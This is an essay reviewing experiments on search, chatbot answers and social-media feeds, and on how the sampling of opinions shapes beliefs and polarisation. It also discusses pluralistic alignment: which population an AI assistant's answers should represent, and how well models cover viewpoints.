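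In three versions of the game, the chatbot had instructions to show only sets that obeyed the true rule, and the versions differed only in how it chose them. If the guess was "goes up by two", the chatbot would confirm it in one version with a set like 8, 10, 12, and contradict it in another with a set like 2, 8, 14. In the third, it would ignore the guess and take the next set from a random list. In a fourth version, the chatbot had no instructions about choosing sets.

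| How the chatbot chose examples | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth version, the chatbot praised players' thinking but had no instructions about the numbers, and 11.8% of players found the rule.

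Players given random examples found the rule five times as often as players with the default chatbot. This comparison was exploratory, but the gap of 23.6 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. Players with the default chatbot became more confident even though almost none of them found the rule, much as the argument predicts.

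Random examples also did better than examples chosen to contradict the player. A likely reason is that a contradicting example such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers in ascending order", while a random one such as 14, 2, 8 rules out both. An assistant that argues against the user's stated opinion can correct only the mistake it targets, but a random sample of views may expose others.

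More players dropped out of the random version, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version. Those who left may have been the most confused. If the same share gave no final rule, and none of those players would have found it, the discovery rate with random examples would be about 25%, still four times the default rate. The confidence figures are harder to correct for drop-out. Designers of assistants may face the same problem, since users can stop using an assistant whose examples confuse them.

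A more basic difference between the puzzle and the resident's question is that each random set of even numbers was a true example of the rule, while a randomly chosen neighbour may be wrong about the shops. A random sample of residents shows what residents think, which is evidence about trade only to the extent that their opinions rest on evidence. A closer counterpart to the puzzle's random sets would be a random selection of streets that already have cycle lanes, with the change in shop takings on each. Batista and Griffiths also caution that their task was abstract and low-stakes, so deep-seated political or social beliefs might respond differently.

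### Narrow questions and broad answers

Users can also narrow a sample of views by how they word a question. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people wrote search terms on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy. Between 9% and 34% of the terms on each topic were one-sided, such as "caffeine health risks". The terms tended to lean toward what the writer already believed, though only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24).

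When 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, but only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief. The resident's question about whether the lane will hurt the shops is slanted in the same way, even if she sincerely wants to know.

Leung and Urminsky tested how narrow searches affect beliefs by randomly assigning people to opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs then differed by 0.29 (crime rates) to 1.39 (nuclear energy) standard deviations. Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 to opposite questions produced gaps of about 0.5 standard deviations on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. Those answers briefly acknowledged the other side, but this evidently did not cancel their slant.

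Asking roughly 65 people to run a second search on caffeine did not make their final beliefs less closely tied to their initial ones than after a single search. They apparently did not notice that their first search was narrow, so they had no reason to word the second differently. In another study, people considered in advance how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

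Users in two studies did not have to do anything to get broader results. In the first, 770 people used a purpose-built search engine to learn how age affects thinking. Half saw results for their own search terms, and the rest saw results covering both sides. Those who saw both sides were more positive about ageing afterwards (3.88 compared with 3.28). In the second, similar study, 793 people got an answer from one of two chatbots. One was told to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros and cons from several perspectives. People who got the broader answer were again more positive (3.98 compared with 3.40). Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. People rated the broad and narrow versions about equally useful and relevant.

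These two studies show that broader answers change beliefs, but not that they make them more accurate, because neither compared beliefs with a correct answer. A study of caffeine did measure beliefs before and after the search, and found a modest benefit. For every point by which two people differed beforehand, they typically still differed by 0.64 points after using their own search terms and by 0.55 points after a broad search, so most of the initial disagreement remained even when the results were balanced.

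An assistant could broaden a question before answering it. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes did this, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but opposite questions about caffeine still led to different beliefs.

Leung and Urminsky expect broader answers to have less effect on polarised topics, where people resist changing their minds. Criticism of President Biden's age inspired the search-engine study about ageing, but they left his name out to avoid triggering party loyalties. Experiments on social media feeds have mostly tested the kind of political questions they avoided.

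### Less from like-minded friends

One of these experiments reduced how much users saw from a like-minded circle. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study 23,377 people during the 2020 American election. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts in some participants' feeds if they came from friends, groups and pages that shared the participant's political leaning. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what these participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

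The change had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes and beliefs, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other). Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. This counts against the idea that showing people less from like-minded sources would change their politics much.

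However, the change involved very little political content. Treated users saw about 16 more posts a day from sources on the other side, out of roughly 255. Political posts made up about 7% of a typical user's feed, so perhaps one of the 16 was about politics. Many of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from sources with no clear leaning. People also get information from television and conversation, which the experiment did not change. Nyhan and colleagues add that reducing like-minded content might have a smaller effect than increasing it would.

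An experiment on X supports this last point. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,965 people who completed a seven-week study in 2023, in which users were randomly assigned to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithm promoted conservative content. Switching it on for people who had used the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who had used the algorithm had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. Similarly, if an assistant had led the resident to follow several accounts that oppose the lane, a later change to its sampling would not make her unfollow them.

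### More from the other side

Other researchers added opposing views instead of removing agreeable ones. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who often used Twitter. They offered some participants $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side.

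Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.60 points among Republicans who could answer every question about the messages, but there were only 53 of them. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but this could be due to chance. These results conflict with Guess and Coppock's finding that people, on average, move in the direction of new information. Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. They note that prominent political figures are more polarised than ordinary voters, and that participants may have reacted against an elite or to seeing more politics in general.

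News from the other side had a different effect in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021), which offered Facebook users subscriptions to four liberal or four conservative news outlets. The sample included 37,492 people, and about half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one, according to a working paper of the same title (Levy, 2019). After two months, people who had subscribed to opposing outlets scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on affective polarisation than people who had subscribed to like-minded ones. The outlets' slant had no detectable effect on political opinions.

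Levy suggests that people learned why the other party thinks as it does without coming to agree with it. A driver who read cyclists' posts might likewise think better of them after learning that they worry about their children's safety, but still expect the bike lane to hurt the shops.

### Newer feeds

Several recent experiments changed the kind of post people saw more than which side it came from. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down or up in the feeds of 1,256 X users. On a 100-degree scale, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party after a week with fewer such posts and 2.5 degrees colder after a week with more. The tone of a feed can therefore affect how people feel about the other party even if nobody adds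 opposing views.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations among 9,386 users, but did not improve knowledge of the news. The ranking that came closest to broadening the range of sources added stories from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings. In a separate analysis, it also reduced polarisation.

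The most explicit attempt at a representative feed was an experiment on the social network Bluesky. A team including the researcher William Brady recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans around the 2024 election and compared three feeds over eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). One favoured posts likely to attract engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users "to make feeds more representative", as Brady puts it in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*.

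The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media redesigning and diversifying feeds* reports that ranking posts by engagement, rather than showing the newest first, increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also made users worse at judging social norms. This is evidence that a feed's sampling affects what people believe about one another. It is weaker evidence for representative sampling, since the newest-first feed also exposed people to less contentious content but did not correct for extreme users.

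### Why some samples change beliefs and others do not

The feed experiments moved opinions and feelings separately.

| Study | Change to the feed | Opinions or knowledge | Feelings toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Bail and colleagues | Prominent accounts from the other side | Republicans more conservative | n/a |
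| Levy | News from the other side, not one's own | No detectable change | Slightly warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | n/a | Warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts or varied news | No gain in news knowledge | Slightly warmer |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | More conservative | No detectable change |

Differences in topic explain part of the contrast with search and chat. People have little reason to defend a guess about a number puzzle, whereas a party's supporters may have defended its policies for years. But topic can't be the whole explanation, because Leung and Urminsky's largest effect was on nuclear energy, which is politically contested.

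How much of people's information an experiment changed may matter more. In the search and chat studies, one page or answer supplied nearly everything people read on the question, and they reported their beliefs right afterwards. The Facebook experiment changed a few political posts a day among many other sources, and measured attitudes weeks later. An assistant that answers the resident's question directly is more like the search studies in this respect. But she would still see her friends' posts in her feed, and Leung and Urminsky did not test whether the effects of a broader answer last.

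People also respond differently to views they have sought out. Someone who types a question wants an answer and may accept unexpected material as part of it. Bail and colleagues paid people to follow an account without telling them what it would post, whereas Levy's participants knew which outlets they were choosing and could ignore any story. This may help explain why opposing material provoked a reaction in Bail's experiment but not in Levy's. However, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that the sources also differed, with opinion leaders in Bail's experiment and news outlets in Levy's.

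Conversation may also work differently from reading posts. In experiments that Starnini and colleagues review, affective polarisation fell after people interacted in mixed groups, but it rose and opinions became more extreme after they interacted in like-minded groups.

### Representative, opposing and balanced samples

"Broader" can mean several things. Suppose 40% of adults in the town expect the lane to cut trade, but eight of the resident's ten friends do. Her assistant can include ten views. As in the earlier example, she starts at 60% and treats each view as independent evidence that is right 60% of the time.

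| Source of the ten views | Expect a fall | Expect no fall | Her confidence in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends | 8 | 2 | 94% |
| A balanced selection | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| A representative sample of adults | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Only people who disagree with her | 0 | 10 | 3% |

A sample of opposing views would mislead her at least as badly as her friends do if she took it at face value. She probably wouldn't, since people tend to see chatbots that disagree with them as biased, and the Republicans in Bail and colleagues' experiment moved further from the opposing views they were shown. Opposing views may help people understand others, as in Levy's experiment, but she can't tell from ten of them how common those views are.

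A balanced selection leaves the resident at 60%, where her own wish had put her. It prevents amplification but doesn't remove her initial bias, and the assistant can produce it without surveying the town. Leung and Urminsky's broad chatbot offered roughly this kind of selection. But a balanced selection makes every dispute look even. If 19 of 20 studies of similar streets found no loss of trade, an answer that cited one study from each side would give the exception as much space as the other 19.

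A representative sample shows how common each view is, but a short answer can leave out minority views. If 10% of residents hold a view, a random sample of ten will miss it about 35% of the time. That could be a serious loss if the 10% are the shopkeepers, who know their own revenue. An assistant could avoid this by reporting the share of people who hold each view and giving the best reasons on each side.

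None of these experiments compared all three kinds of sample on one disputed question. Batista and Griffiths came closest, using random and contradicting examples in the same puzzle. But they had no balanced condition, and their players had no stake in the answer. A direct test could give drivers and cyclists the same evidence about a street where the effect on trade is already known, vary only the sample of opinions shown with it, and measure accuracy and bias.

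## Which population a representative answer should represent

The target population in the last example was all adults in the town. For many questions the right target is less obvious, and the choice can reverse the answer. Suppose the government proposes free parking in every town centre, and the resident asks her assistant whether this is a good idea. The assistant could truthfully report any of the following (the figures are invented for illustration).

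| Target population | Support | Oppose | Accurate summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends | 90% | 10% | Almost everyone supports it |
| Adults in her town | 60% | 40% | Most people support it |
| Adults in her country | 45% | 55% | A narrow majority opposes it |
| Transport economists | 20% | 80% | Most specialists oppose it |

A majority in a town can favour something that a majority in the whole country opposes, so "representative" has no definite meaning without a named population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* from a review of 70 works on how language models handle disagreement.

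The best population to represent depends on what the resident wants to know. If she wonders whether the proposal would pass a national referendum, the answer should represent the country's voters. If her council can opt out, the town's views matter more. If she wants to know whether free parking brings in shoppers, evidence about trade would help her more than any of the four percentages.

A correct overall figure can hide errors about which groups hold which views. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. Suppose these are drivers and non-drivers, and 80% of drivers and 20% of non-drivers support free parking. Overall support is 50%, but a model that swapped the two groups' figures would also report 50%. Checking each group separately would reveal the error, but it takes more data, since a survey of 500 residents might include only five shopkeepers.

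Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that it is unclear which population a general assistant such as ChatGPT should represent. They add that for many open-ended questions, there may be no data on how often people give each answer. For example, a national pollster is unlikely to have asked about one shopping street.

### Three aims for an answer

*Distributional pluralism*, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, means that a model gives each answer as often as the target population does. That is, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in population g who would give it. Taken literally, this means that if 60% of the town supports free parking, 60% of the assistant's replies should too. That suits a simulated survey, but a resident who asks once would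 get only one randomly chosen view. To tell her how opinion is divided, the assistant would have to state the percentages in a single answer.

*Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Wu and Bodhwani measure success by coverage, the share of reasonable views that an answer includes, and validity, the share of its included views that are reasonable. If there are five reasonable views and an answer presents three of them plus one unreasonable view, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. Without the validity measure, a model could improve its score by adding views indiscriminately.

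A third aim is to weight views by the evidence for them, regardless of how many people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues don't define this as a kind of pluralism, but their framework is compatible with it because they count an answer as correct, rather than merely reasonable, if people can conclusively verify it. Their third kind is *steerable pluralism*, the ability to answer faithfully from a particular perspective.

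Under the first aim, the assistant would tell the resident that the town is split 60–40 on free parking. Under the second, it would also give her the view of the few people who want to ban cars from the centre. Under the third, it would start with what happened to trade in towns that made parking free.

### How many views models cover

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well answers from eight language models covered the viewpoints of 1,208 Americans. The 60 questions were on subjects from gun control to parenting. Each participant gave their own view on three questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers treated each group of people who voted alike as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the model's answer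 an average rating of at least 4.

The models covered 39% of viewpoints on average, with little difference between them. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the figure to only 69%. On gun control, the team found six viewpoints. Seven models covered none of them, while o4-mini covered two: support for stricter laws, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position held by about 5%. So o4-mini covered a third of the viewpoints but represented about two-thirds of the participants.

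Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters raised the average score to only 48%. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 52%, and seven of the eight models scored below that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. So some of the shortfall may come from the strict threshold rather than from missing views.

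The team later used a language model to predict how people would rate three newer models on the 15 political questions. Estimated coverage was 35% for Grok-4, 33% for GPT-5.1 and 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, none higher than the best older model's. Training can help models cover more viewpoints. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to do this, and they outperformed larger models that had only been told to.

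In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the views in about 1,200 Reddit threads and found that the models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. They also asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions about a personal quarrel had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time when the user was neutral and 71.2% when the user had taken a side, according to their response to the paper's reviewers. A personalised assistant may therefore be worse at both presenting the range of opinion and judging which opinions are common. The study's target population was Reddit users, who are not typical of the public.

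### How well models estimate what groups think

If nobody has surveyed the town, the assistant could use its own model to estimate opinion there. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking a model directly for the distribution of opinion gave better estimates than asking it to answer as one individual. Accuracy varied predictably between questions and groups, so the paper proposes using models where they are likely to be accurate and polling people elsewhere.

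*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents another method for improving the estimates, which models disagreement within demographic groups as well as between them. It reduced the distance between estimated and real opinion distributions by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with an earlier method, although the remaining error can still be too large for a given use. Models can also learn from survey data. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), the benefit extends imperfectly to new questions in the same domain, and models tuned on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost creative ability. Researchers usually test these methods on national questions, which are very different from a dispute about one street.

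Estimates for particular groups are less trustworthy, and two studies seem to disagree about why. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2% of the size of their error, and not reliably toward what the new group thought. Race had the weakest effect. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found instead that models greatly overstated the effect of identity. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in simulated answers.

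Both results can hold if a model understates the differences between groups and understates the differences within each group even more. Suppose drivers rate free parking 60 out of 100 on average and non-drivers rate it 40, with individuals typically 30 points from their group's average. Whether someone drives then explains 10% of the variation in ratings. If a model puts the averages at 52 and 48 but individuals only 1.5 points from them, driving explains 64%, even though the gap between groups has shrunk from 20 points to 4. The resident would wrongly conclude that drivers all think alike, and she would underestimate how much they differ from non-drivers.

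In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), researchers had five models describe themselves as members of various groups. Portrayals of marginalised gender and ethnic groups tended to be less varied than those of other groups and to repeat more patterns, which may be stereotypical. A summary of simulated opinion could therefore be worst at representing the people a representative answer should help to include.

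### Settled facts and minority views

Covering every view can create false balance, in which a discredited claim gets the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, although they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this.

It also helps to separate facts from values. Whether free parking attracts shoppers is a factual question, so the assistant should follow the best studies even if most residents disagree with them. Counting economists is not the same as weighing the evidence, since many of them may rely on the same study. Economists also have no special authority on whether extra trade would justify extra traffic, which is a question of values.

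On questions of values, most people seem to accept balance. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues without knowing which model had written them. Some answers argued for one side, while others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of the balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers that argued only for the participant's own side scored about 0.75.

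Balance reduced approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray, Yang and colleagues measured approval, not changes in belief, so a balanced answer that both sides approved of could still leave both misinformed.

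Matching a population has the opposite weakness, because it can leave out rare views. Wu and Bodhwani describe a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. By a standard measure, the prediction assigns only 10% of the group to the wrong answer, but it omits their view entirely. They recommend checking for missing views separately.

Giving every view equal space protects small groups, but the balance depends on how someone divides the views. Splitting opposition to free parking into "it costs too much" and "it causes traffic" would double the opponents' space even if nobody changed their mind. Stating each view's share of support, as suggested earlier for minority views, would limit this distortion.

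### Privacy and control over the target

Resampling a circle requires an estimate of each friend's bias. An assistant might have to infer from a friend's posts whether she drives and how much she cares about parking, though she may never have used the assistant or agreed to be profiled. A record that the resident herself wants free parking could help the assistant correct for that wish, but it could equally help the assistant flatter her. Mundada and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant would give a narrower answer if it knew her side.

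This is a serious objection to resampling, but it applies much less to sampling the wider population. A survey of the town needs volunteers and some facts about them, such as whether they drive, but no profile of the resident or her friends. An assistant could show the survey result to everyone who asks.

Whoever operates the assistant also gains power by choosing the target population. A company that favoured free parking could cite the town's 60% support, while one that opposed it could cite the country's 45%, and both figures would be accurate. Simulated opinion increases this power because it costs so little to produce. *Readable, Faithful, Used* warns that the same methods can "manufacture apparently representative public opinion".

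An assistant that quotes whatever posts it finds in effect represents people who post, even if nobody explicitly chose that population. Disclosure would at least let outsiders check the choice. Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to report their aim, the population, how they sampled it, how they collected people's and models' answers, and which measure tests the claim. Companies could publish the same details about their assistants. According to Stray, Yang and colleagues, AI companies currently keep their own neutrality tests proprietary and disclose few details of their methods.

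### When the user asks only about her friends

Sometimes the answer should represent the user's social circle. If the resident asks what her friends think of free parking because she is planning a dinner and wants to avoid an argument, a national survey would not help her. This is a case for steerable pluralism, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats as including personalisation.

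The assistant should still describe the circle accurately, including the one friend in ten who opposes the plan. The problem arises when she asks whether free parking is a good idea and the assistant answers with her friends' opinion. Even if she asks only what her friends think, she might conclude from their views that the plan is good, and an assistant can't prevent this without answering a question she did not ask. The assistant could briefly offer to show what the rest of the town thinks, which would respect her request and remind her that her friends may be unusual.

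### Labels, comparisons and user choice

There are several ways to make the target visible to the resident.

| Remedy | What she would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label the source | Nine of your ten friends support free parking | She may still treat her friends as typical |
| Add a wider population | The same, with 60% support in the town and 45% in the country | It requires reliable surveys |
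| Let her set the target | A choice of friends, town, country or specialists | She may always choose her friends |

Experiments without an assistant offer some guidance. A label may not be enough, since people in Charness and colleagues' networks knew they were seeing only their neighbours and still treated them as typical. A pointed reminder of what is missing, like the one in Enke's experiment, might work better. Labels can also backfire if they lead users to give extra weight to people like themselves, as in the "blaps" experiments.

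Wider information nearly removed the error in Charness and colleagues' experiment, but participants saw it instead of their neighbours' choices. The resident would see two figures side by side and could dismiss the less welcome one. She would also need to know that the town's figure came from a survey, not a model's guess.

Letting users choose the target population answers part of the objection about the operator's power, but it creates another opportunity for motivated bias, since people may choose sources that agree with them, as Proma and colleagues' participants did. The default would therefore matter a lot. An assistant could start with the population that the decision affects, name it in the answer, and let the resident switch to another. For free parking in every town centre, it would show her the country's 45% first and let her switch to her friends' 90%.
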